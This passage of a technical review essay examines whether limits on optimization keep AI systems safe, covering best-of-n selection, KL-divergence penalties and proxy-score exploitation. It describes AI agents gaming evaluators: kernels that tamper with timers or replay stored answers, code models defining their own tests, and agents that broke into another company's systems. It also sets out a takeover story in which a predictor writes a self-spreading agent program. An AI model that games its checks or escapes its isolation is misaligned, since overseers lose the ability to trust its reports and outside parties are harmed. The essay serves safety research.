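| Hidden work | Runs calculations where the timer doesn't record them | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored output | Saves an answer during checking and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

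A kernel that calculates too imprecisely still only performs its calculation, and it passes because the correctness check is looser than its designers intended. A kernel that alters the timer interferes with the evaluator itself. It can do this because the evaluator has to run the kernel to time it, whereas a proof checker can examine a finished proof without giving it control of the computer.

Selection could make either kind of exploit more common in the final results. Lin and colleagues' system runs several agents on each problem, shares their valid kernels with the next group, and then keeps the fastest. Suppose each submission had an independent 14.5% chance of being a hack, and every undetected hack appeared faster than every honest kernel. The submission that appeared fastest out of eight would then be a hack 71% of the time.

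The benchmark's defences include random inputs, checks for altered timing functions and an AI judge that reads the code. A kernel that seems to run faster than the estimated hardware limit also prompts an inspection. The 14.5% figure covers only the hacks these defences caught and may include some false alarms. None of these exploits involved gathering resources or resisting correction, so the result is evidence about reward hacking and not directly about goal-directed danger.

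An Amazon team reached first place on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards in November 2026 with a much larger search, running more than 1,000 agents at once (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *CompoundingKernel*). The team warns that a search strong enough to find fast kernels will also find gaps in any checker. Its own search found reward hacks, and the team added checks to catch them before submitting anything.

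Here too, the number of agents is a poor measure of the search. Early in the run, agents queued while the chips were mostly idle. A restart that moved compilation out of the queue, along with several other changes, multiplied the number of kernels evaluated per hour by 3.6 on the same chips.

All 235 of Amazon's final kernels passed the benchmark's correctness tests, but that is weaker evidence of correctness than a Lean proof because no finite set of tests covers every input. One early kernel ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed every official test, but failed on inputs of other sizes in the team's wider tests. Formally verifying the finished kernels would be hard because their median length is about 7,000 lines and the formal tools that Qu and colleagues examined can't model some of the chip's operations.

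### A dangerous plan from a harmless predictor

The main reply to the generality objection is that a system with no goals and no access to the outside world can still propose a dangerous plan. *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post, makes this argument through a story about a text predictor that has better intuition than any human but is not an agent and only answers questions.

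A user asks the predictor for a way to get a lot of paperclips. It first gives ordinary suggestions, such as buying them online. When the user asks for more ideas, it writes a short program that repeatedly asks a language model for ways to get paperclips, has the model turn each one into code, and runs the code. The predictor has learned to give effective answers, and a program that pursues a goal is an effective answer, so it writes one without having paperclips or its own survival as a goal.

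In what the post calls the true ending, the user doesn't run the program. The post also describes what might happen if the user did. The program might crash or place some unwanted orders. In the worst case, copies of the model improve the program, coordinate with one another and spread to other computers until they form a powerful agent that cares only about paperclips. Soares made a similar point about plans for curing cancer, which might include an instruction to run a reasoning system.

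This argument challenges the idea that a narrow action set is enough for safety. The predictor can only write text, but somebody can run the text as a program or follow it as advice. In the post's examples of tighter restrictions, a predictor forbidden to call itself suggests calling another model, and one asked only for advice about a paperclip factory helps invent self-replicating machines.

The last restriction limits it to improving ordinary technology, which leads to better computers that let somebody else build a dangerous AI. That step is less convincing, because the same could be said of almost any useful human research.

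A commenter objects that the post presents a high-level intuition as an argument. The commenter says the post treats agency as independent of optimization power, which is false under any reasonable definition of the two. The story also assumes that the predictor searches for the most effective plan, but a model that imitates human writing might keep suggesting what people usually suggest, such as a stationery shop.

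Selection could make a dangerous plan the usual answer even if the model rarely proposes it. If the model writes a dangerous but effective program once in 1,000 answers, and a proxy for the number of paperclips always ranks that program highest, best-of-1,000 will return it more often than not. The generator must be general enough to write such a program, though. If it could only list shops and prices, best-of-1,000 would find the cheapest shop.

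The post's argument therefore applies when a capable model can propose almost any means, the score rewards effectiveness, and somebody or something carries out the result. It doesn't show that all strong optimization is dangerous. For example, a very precise measurement of a table is only a number, although the search for better ways to measure it might involve dangerous equipment.

### When narrowness holds

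Narrowness guarantees safety when every output the system could produce is harmless where it ends up. The chess engine meets this condition because its output can only move pieces on a board. A general language model can meet it too if a developer puts it behind a program that accepts only legal chess moves. The model may know a lot about computer security, but if it has 32 legal moves each turn, 40 moves can transmit at most 200 bits, or 25 ordinary text characters.

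The guarantee also depends on what other people and machines do with the moves. In Taylor's share-trading example, the narrow choices became dangerous only because another computer ran the recorded sequence as software. A developer therefore has to consider what the recipient can do with a whole sequence of outputs, as well as the effect of each output alone.

A general generator breaks the guarantee when its output can become code or instructions with effects beyond the task. A narrow target restores the guarantee only if the check covers everything that matters. Lean can make a theorem safe to rely on because people only need to know that it is true. But a kernel must be correct on untested inputs, and a business plan must be lawful and honest as well as profitable.

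Isolation can narrow an agent's action set, but the barrier is usually software that a capable agent may be able to get past. Phan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which agents with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. A chess engine cannot attempt such an attack because it can generate only chess moves, but a general agent may be able to raise its score that way.

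## Whether a small divergence keeps behaviour safe

If the amount of optimization at least limits how dangerous a policy can be, a policy that stays close to a safe base policy should also be safe. Developers often rely on this idea when they train language models by reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty that lowers the reward as the model moves away from the starting model. The starting model has usually learned to predict human writing, so developers hope the trained model won't do things that people wouldn't do.

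Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a small divergence from the base policy does not ensure safe behaviour. The upper limits on harm from best-of-n and from KL divergence still hold, but both depend on the base policy's own chance of harm. A base policy that only imitates people may be much more likely to cause harm than they are.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

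Suppose a person would never delete a company's backups, but a model trained to imitate that person gives deletion a probability of 0.001. The person's behaviour diverges from the model's by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual standard. A policy that always deletes the backups diverges from the model by ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, which is within a budget of 10 nats even though the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

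Training a model to predict a person averages over what the person does, so it barely penalizes the model for giving a little probability to things the person never does. A limit on an optimizer's divergence from that model averages over what the optimizer does, which may be those same things. Cohen and colleagues prove that the person and the optimizer can both be arbitrarily close to the model while the optimizer's divergence from the person is infinite.

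Another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Even if the base policy were the person rather than an imitation, a 1% limit on this distance would let an optimizer do, 1% of the time, something the person never does. A finite KL divergence from the person would rule that out.

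### Why a careful imitator leaves room for an optimizer

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator, which considers every computer program that might be generating the person's actions. A program L bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so the imitator favours simple explanations. It raises the weight of programs that predict the person well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

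Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the score, E an event that has never happened before, and v any expected score below the best achievable. When E happens, there is a policy with an expected score above v for which

KL from the imitator < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·h) + d bits,

where h is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that joins the parts together. The divergence covers all the remaining steps, however many there are. The proof has five steps, with Δ standing for the sum on the right.

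1. Take any program the imitator is considering and write a second version, which behaves identically until E happens and then searches for high-scoring actions. The second version is at most Δ bits longer.
2. The second version therefore starts with at least 2⁻ᐃ times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights.
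4. Every program has such a second version. When E first happens, the versions that start optimizing together hold at least 2⁻ᐃ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᐃ times the probability that the optimizer gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

The imitator has no data on what the person does after E, so it is right not to rule out a simple change in behaviour. The problem comes from adding an optimizer, which searches for behaviour the imitator hasn't ruled out.

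Step 5 also limits the largest density ratio, which the best-of-n guarantee depends on. If Δ were 10 bits, the imitator would start optimizing in at least about one run in 1,000, and best-of-1,000 could select such a run. So the theorem is relevant to inference-time selection as well as training.

More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that is still unprecedented more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as the events, since reaching step 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, is unprecedented but takes only a few symbols to describe. A policy can copy the imitator until such a step, which adds no divergence, and then use all the divergence it is allowed. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since new road conditions keep turning up despite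 enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy is nearby. To conclude that such a policy is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent could take control of its own reward and that only unsafe strategies of this kind would keep the reward near its maximum permanently.

Nobody has calculated Δ for a real system. If it were 1,000 bits, the theorem would place the optimizer within 693 nats of the imitator, which doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. But a long-running agent could reach 693 nats without much notice, since an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to that in about 69,000 tokens.

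### The silent teacher

To test whether part of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy wrote a student's lines in a chat, and the agent wrote the teacher's. For each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each chat ended at 256 tokens.

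The base policy was Mixtral itself. The experimenters first tried the usual per-token penalty, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a rewarding strategy. With a stronger penalty, the agent never learned anything. They then built a network that couldn't exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per chat.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the sentiment model scored at a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the chat. It used much of its budget on the first few empty messages and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same change but made it less reliably.

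GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimized policy.

| Less optimized vs. more optimized | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model vs. 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model vs. 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10 nats vs. 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Staying silent adds little divergence once the silence has begun. Suppose Mixtral would leave each of the teacher's first three messages empty 1% of the time but, once those three were empty, would leave each later message empty 90% of the time. If the agent always makes the messages empty, the first three add 13.8 nats to the divergence, and the next 20 add only 2.1. Mixtral has learned that patterns in a text tend to continue, so most of the divergence comes from starting the pattern.

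So a longer chat needn't make the change in behaviour smaller. The experimenters retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

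They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If people do this less often than that, a policy that always did it would be more than 10 nats from human behaviour, however close it was to Mixtral. The frequency is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations. The 10-nat teacher also wasn't always silent.

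The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence probably earned close to the maximum reward, but its simplicity didn't come from being optimal, so the result doesn't confirm that the best strategies tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs and discarded one because it learned too little. The damage was also modest, since a silent teacher is unhelpful and perhaps condescending but not dangerous.

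The experiment's main limitation for the dispute about inference-time optimization is that the experimenters trained the teacher. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion complete chats to reach 20 nats under the usual formula. Choosing each message separately, which the experiment didn't test, would take much less computation, because a program could select an empty message a few times and let Mixtral continue the pattern.

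### Sentences and plans

*how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a question on the forum LessWrong, presents a more hopeful view. It describes an imaginary machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by blowing the building up. The questioner thinks solutions like this were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models. One possible reason is that newer training algorithms limit how much each update can change the probabilities of actions. A model rewarded for carrying someone out through the front door wouldn't usually try explosives unless something similar had worked before.

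The questioner concedes that developers would want to limit changes in outcomes, not actions. A limit on each update also doesn't limit the total change after thousands of updates.

One reply is that a KL penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, so it keeps the text fluent but still lets the model write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to cheating. Formally this isn't quite right, since the divergence covers everything the model writes, including its plans. But a plan may add very little to the divergence, because only an unusual sentence such as "I'll edit the tests" adds to it, and the model can then continue exactly as the base policy would. The silent teacher fits this view well.

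A commenter on the LessWrong post by Cohen and colleagues suggests checking that behaviour looks normal at every scale, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. The silent chats would probably have strange summaries. However, summarizing discards information, so the summaries can't diverge from the base policy's summaries by more than the full texts do. A separate limit on summaries would help only if it were stricter than the limit on full texts, or if it used a better estimate of what people do.

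Experiments with KL penalties give mixed results. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which let the model define its own test function and accepted any function that ran without an error. These are the results under the system prompt used in training.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
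|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Staying close to the base policy did prevent hacking here, which supports a ceiling on divergence. But the ordinary penalty also lost most of the improvement, while a penalty on a different prompt kept it, so where the divergence was measured mattered a great deal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in simpler environments. When the best policy was far from a known safe one, often no penalty could stop hacking and still allow the improvement.

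A KL penalty doesn't always prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty strengths while training a model against an AI judge, and reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at all four. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests why results might differ. The penalty keeps the model close to the base policy's mix of honest and dishonest successes, so it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of the paper's experiments, training without the penalty reached the better mix, and a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

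Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that models forget less of their existing abilities when training on a new task moves them less from the base policy. If refusing harmful requests behaves like other abilities, a small divergence should help preserve it. But a small divergence would preserve a base policy's bad habits just as well.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator, an approach they summarize as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), keeps a list of the most credible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

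If the list includes the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Divergence is calculated by dividing the policy's probabilities by those of the imitator or the person, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so a policy diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the person. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do.

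In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million models of the agent. After 1,000 steps, five models that it still rated plausible gave one combination of restaurant features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it used the lowest, 0.11. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Only about 12,300 of those steps involved a request from a client, so it asked for help on about 4% of requests.

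Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the chance of asking for help falls toward zero. For the toy example, their bound on the sum of the cubes of these chances is around 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The sum could never exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the small number of questions observed.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic tasks, and no leading language model works this way. The guarantee requires the candidates to include a correct model of the person, and the designers to guess that model's initial weight. If no action is likely under all the credible models, the system can't act without help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward an approximation, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

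Keeping a system near human behaviour would also limit its performance. They expect such a system to produce "decently-superhuman" results at best. One commenter on their post objected that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they wouldn't have taken the same steps to reach it. A limit on unusual behaviour rules out some of those steps along with the harmful ones.

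### Which base policy

Developers can move the starting point from which they measure divergence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study *reference resets*, which change the KL penalty's reference policy during training. They find that resets lead to regions where the reward is more accurate. But after a reset, a small divergence from the latest reference no longer implies a small divergence from the original model.

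Suppose a model cheats on 0.1% of tasks, and four rounds of training raise this to 5%, 30%, 70% and 99%. If nothing else changes, the model after each round diverges from the previous one by less than 0.35 nats, but the final model diverges from the original by 6.78 nats. A developer who reported only the divergence from the last round would report 0.31 nats.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent models omit it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without it. That paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without fixing the proxy.

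Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models for agentic tasks. The resulting model is the base policy for any selection at inference time, but it no longer just predicts what a person would write. The programming model that Zhao and colleagues trained without a penalty cheated in about half of its single answers. An ordinary answer from that model has zero bits of selection and zero divergence when measured from the model itself. If the original model would have cheated once in 1,000 answers, the same behaviour comes from a policy at least 2.76 nats away from the original.

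Zero bits of selection therefore doesn't guarantee that the plan in a single answer is safe. At n = 1, the upper bound on the chance of harm from best-of-n sampling is p, the model's own chance of harm. For a model trained to act as an agent, we can't assume that p is close to a person's chance of harm.

### A measurement that would help settle it

Testers could measure how many nats of divergence from the base policy a harmful plan requires without drawing billions of samples, because a language model gives a probability for any text. They could write out a harmful course of action in a realistic environment and add up the negative log probabilities that the base policy gives to the agent's own tokens. If the total is 15 nats, a policy with a divergence budget of 15 nats could follow that course every time. The divergence needed to cause the same harm may be lower, since other wordings and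 other routes to it add to the base policy's chance of causing it.

A useful test would compare the divergence that harmful behaviour requires in familiar and new situations, across models trained on increasing amounts of data. The theorem suggests that simple harmful behaviour should still require little divergence in new situations, even as the imitation improves. If the required divergence instead rose to hundreds of nats, a limit of 10 would offer real protection, at least against the harms that testers had thought to measure.

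To test whether optimizers find the harmful plans that a small divergence allows, experimenters could compare a purely predictive model with a version trained as an agent. They would optimize both for a score that a harmful plan would raise, using best-of-n and KL-limited training at the same total divergence in a sealed environment. They would then count harmful plans, including those in single unselected answers. If the two base policies produced very different amounts of harm at the same divergence, developers could learn little from the divergence without separately measuring the base policy.

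## Whether exploitation of the score grows with the amount of search

If the magnitude view is right about exploitation, a system that searches more should find more outputs that its proxy score overrates. Researchers have tested this on chat answers, mathematics problems, robot arms and large programs. They keep the base policy and the proxy score fixed, draw more candidates, and evaluate the selected outputs with a better measure of what people want.

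### The 2022 curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000.

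The gold score rose at first and then fell. With the base policy's average gold score set at zero, and d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the experimenters could optimize harder against them before the gold score fell.

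The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, for example, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples and found that it still fit when they tested it at 60,000.

They also replaced the language model with a 6-billion-parameter one. This model started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the proxy overrated its answers by almost the same amount. In this comparison of only two language model sizes, the damage depended much more on the proxy than on the model being optimized.

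At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had produced less improvement than best-of-n before the peak and less damage after it. Best-of-n only reweights the base policy's answers by score, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can increase divergence through changes unrelated to the score. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

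The two methods looked much more alike when the experimenters plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods directly raise. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher gold score. Proxy scores also aren't comparable across searches that use different proxies, because each proxy has its own scale.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. The researchers did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

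### The top of the score range

More recent work explains why some evaluators get worse with more search and others don't. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u of the proxy score, with u running from 0 to 1. Since the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ on this scale, the average true quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1.

With 64 samples, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of proxy scores. An additional sample matters only if it beats the best one so far, so its value depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near the percentile 1 − 1/n. A proxy can rank ordinary answers very well and still rank the highest-scoring ones badly.

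*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the average true reward can change as the number of samples, n, grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that no other pattern is possible for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and in the top thousandth, and 0 everywhere else. The average true reward then rises to 0.61 at 3 samples, falls to 0.05 at 45 and rises again to 0.63 at 1,000.

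Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that allows for this case, showing that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first decline. Otherwise, V(n) may rise again after the first decline.

To see how common declines are, Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Each prompt had 32 answers that a program or an answer key could check. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and benchmark, the top eighth of answers by proxy score were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming benchmark.

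One of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate with 2 samples and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as a second sample was added. Between 1 and 32 samples, it fell by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with the much larger Nemotron-340B. Across the six, using half of the data to choose a smaller number of samples improved accuracy on the other half by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32.

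The spread of a reward model's highest scores did not predict where a lower n would help, so knowing whether the scores have heavy or light tails isn't enough to predict this. Gui and colleagues also needed to know which high-scoring answers were correct. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted the problem about as well as their own measure of the top scores.

Even the input format can change the result. With one reward model, Tulu, accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 64 samples when the model received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and fell by 6 points by 256, although the pool of answers was the same. Hiding the question while keeping the chat format didn't cause a clear decline, so the change of format may have caused the earlier one.

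These results cover only small searches. If a proxy is wrong only about the top-scoring millionth of outputs, the error can change the average quality of best-of-32 results by at most 0.0032% of the quality range. Best-of-1,000,000 would return one of those outputs about 63% of the time. So a developer who has tested 32 samples per prompt can't rule out a sharp decline in quality in a search thousands of times larger.

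### Rules that limit the damage

The loss from overrated outputs has a worst-case limit that grows with n. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy over the base policy's outputs, meaning the square root of the average squared error. The average error over the selected outputs is the base policy's average of density ratio times error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average squared density ratio. Best-of-n never has a density ratio above n, so that average is at most n, which gives

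average error after selection ≤ ε√n.

If the error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 with 100 samples, and with 10,000 it is 1, the whole scale.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) combines this term with one that falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. Apart from logarithmic factors, the n that balances the two is proportional to ε to the power −2/3, so reducing the error a thousandfold allows only about 100 times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with √n in some cases, so no better analysis could remove that term from the general guarantee.

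They propose a different selection rule, *inference-time pessimism*, with a setting β for how cautious it is. The rule aims for a density ratio of

max(0, (proxy score − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to R, no output can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, however many samples the program draws. Additional samples only help it to approximate the same policy more closely, so the guarantee doesn't get worse with n.

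Under this rule, the number of candidates does not by itself determine the strength of selection. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest density ratio is 11, or about 3.5 bits. If a program drew a million candidates, an inspector who counted only the candidates would estimate about 20 bits of selection. Like a quantilizer, the rule limits the density ratio.

Another approach changes the score to penalize unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so they used the prediction error to calculate a penalty and subtracted it from the proxy score. They tested this on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, with up to 512 samples per question.

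| Benchmark | Score used for selection | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward model with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Penalty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
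| | Reward model with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Every result at 512 samples represents 9 bits of selection from the same language model, yet accuracy on BigBench-Hard ranged from 1.7% to 22.1% depending on the score. The most accurate score there left out the reward model and selected the answer the penalty network rated most typical, even though that network had trained only on school mathematics. Combining the penalty with the reward model did not completely stop accuracy from declining as samples increased. At 512 samples, accuracy was about 2 points below its peak on both mathematics benchmarks and 7.5 points below on BigBench-Hard.

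Khalaf and colleagues tested a milder remedy. Their program picks a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance, and they use a sample of true scores to set how strongly it favours them. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, this gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 or more candidates. The true scores it requires are hardest to get for ambitious tasks.

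The search method also matters. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) compares best-of-n with a method that refines an answer using the reward model's gradients. With the same reward model, best-of-n's accuracy fell as its proxy score kept rising, while the gradient-based method's proxy score levelled off and its accuracy held up better.

Averaging several evaluators also reduces exploitation, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that a search can still exploit the errors they share. This supports the commenter who argued that combining checks on a plan stops working once the only errors left are ones that all the checks share.

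### Selection behind a safety filter

Developers often filter answers for safety before selecting one. The program draws n answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this procedure can return unsafe answers more often as n grows, because the filter misses a few unsafe answers and the reward model may rank them highest.

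For a score threshold t, let a(t) be the probability that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Wachi and colleagues prove that the program almost surely returns an unsafe answer as n tends to infinity if some choice of threshold for each n makes

n·a(t) → 0 and n·b(t) → ∞.

The expected number of safe candidates above the threshold shrinks to zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. For example, suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than every safe answer. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99%. A better filter that cut the 1% to 0.01% would only delay the failure, because best-of-10,000 would again return an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time.

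The rate of unsafe answers stops growing with n if the program limits its *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average density ratio over the answers the program returns, minus 1. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among everything that passes the filter, and C the average density ratio relative to that filtered distribution. Then

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the ceiling is about 11% whether the program draws 100 answers or a million.

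Limiting chi-squared divergence protects much more than limiting KL divergence when harm is rare, though less than limiting the largest density ratio. The table applies all three limits to a base policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm.

| What the developer limits | Limit | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| Average density ratio | 1,000 | 0.001 |
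| KL divergence | 6.91 nats | 0.37 |

A policy with an average density ratio of 1,000 has a KL divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. For such a policy, reporting only the KL divergence would raise the upper bound on harm more than 300-fold.

Wachi and colleagues tested the effect on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the selected answer was unsafe. When the reward model Beaver ranked the answers, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When another reward model, Skywork, ranked them, the share fell to 6.8%.

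Both tests used the same answers, filter and safety labels. At 256 samples with either reward model, 1.6% of selected answers were unsafe because no safe answer was available. Another 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork were unsafe because an unsafe answer outscored every safe one. The same increase in search therefore made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork.

Limiting how strongly selection concentrates on high-scoring answers isn't always safer. When Skywork scored 256 samples, a rule that limited chi-squared divergence selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-n. Skywork ranked safe answers well over this range of sample counts, so limiting selection lost some of the benefit.

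The theorem assumes independent candidates, so it doesn't cover tree search or agents that revise their work after seeing a score. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods could amplify a filter's mistakes more strongly.

### Robot arms with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements for a simulated robot. At each decision, their program sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, simulated each one, and carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress.

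The experimenters used either an accurate simulator or one with deliberate errors. In some tests they added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In others they made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran each of the 60 tasks ten times per setting, and counted a run as a safe completion only if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, such as the rule against touching a simulated human hand.

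| Tasks and simulator | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, accurate | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, faulty | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

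On average across all tasks, searching with a faulty simulator still helped slightly, though it prevented far fewer violations than searching with an accurate one. Khattar and colleagues picked the groups that got worse as examples after seeing the results, and each single-task row has only ten runs per setting. The decline in the hardest human-safety tasks persisted when they increased the runs to 18 per task. However, the predicted score in that group also fell when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, so it isn't a clear case of behaviour getting worse while the score rises.

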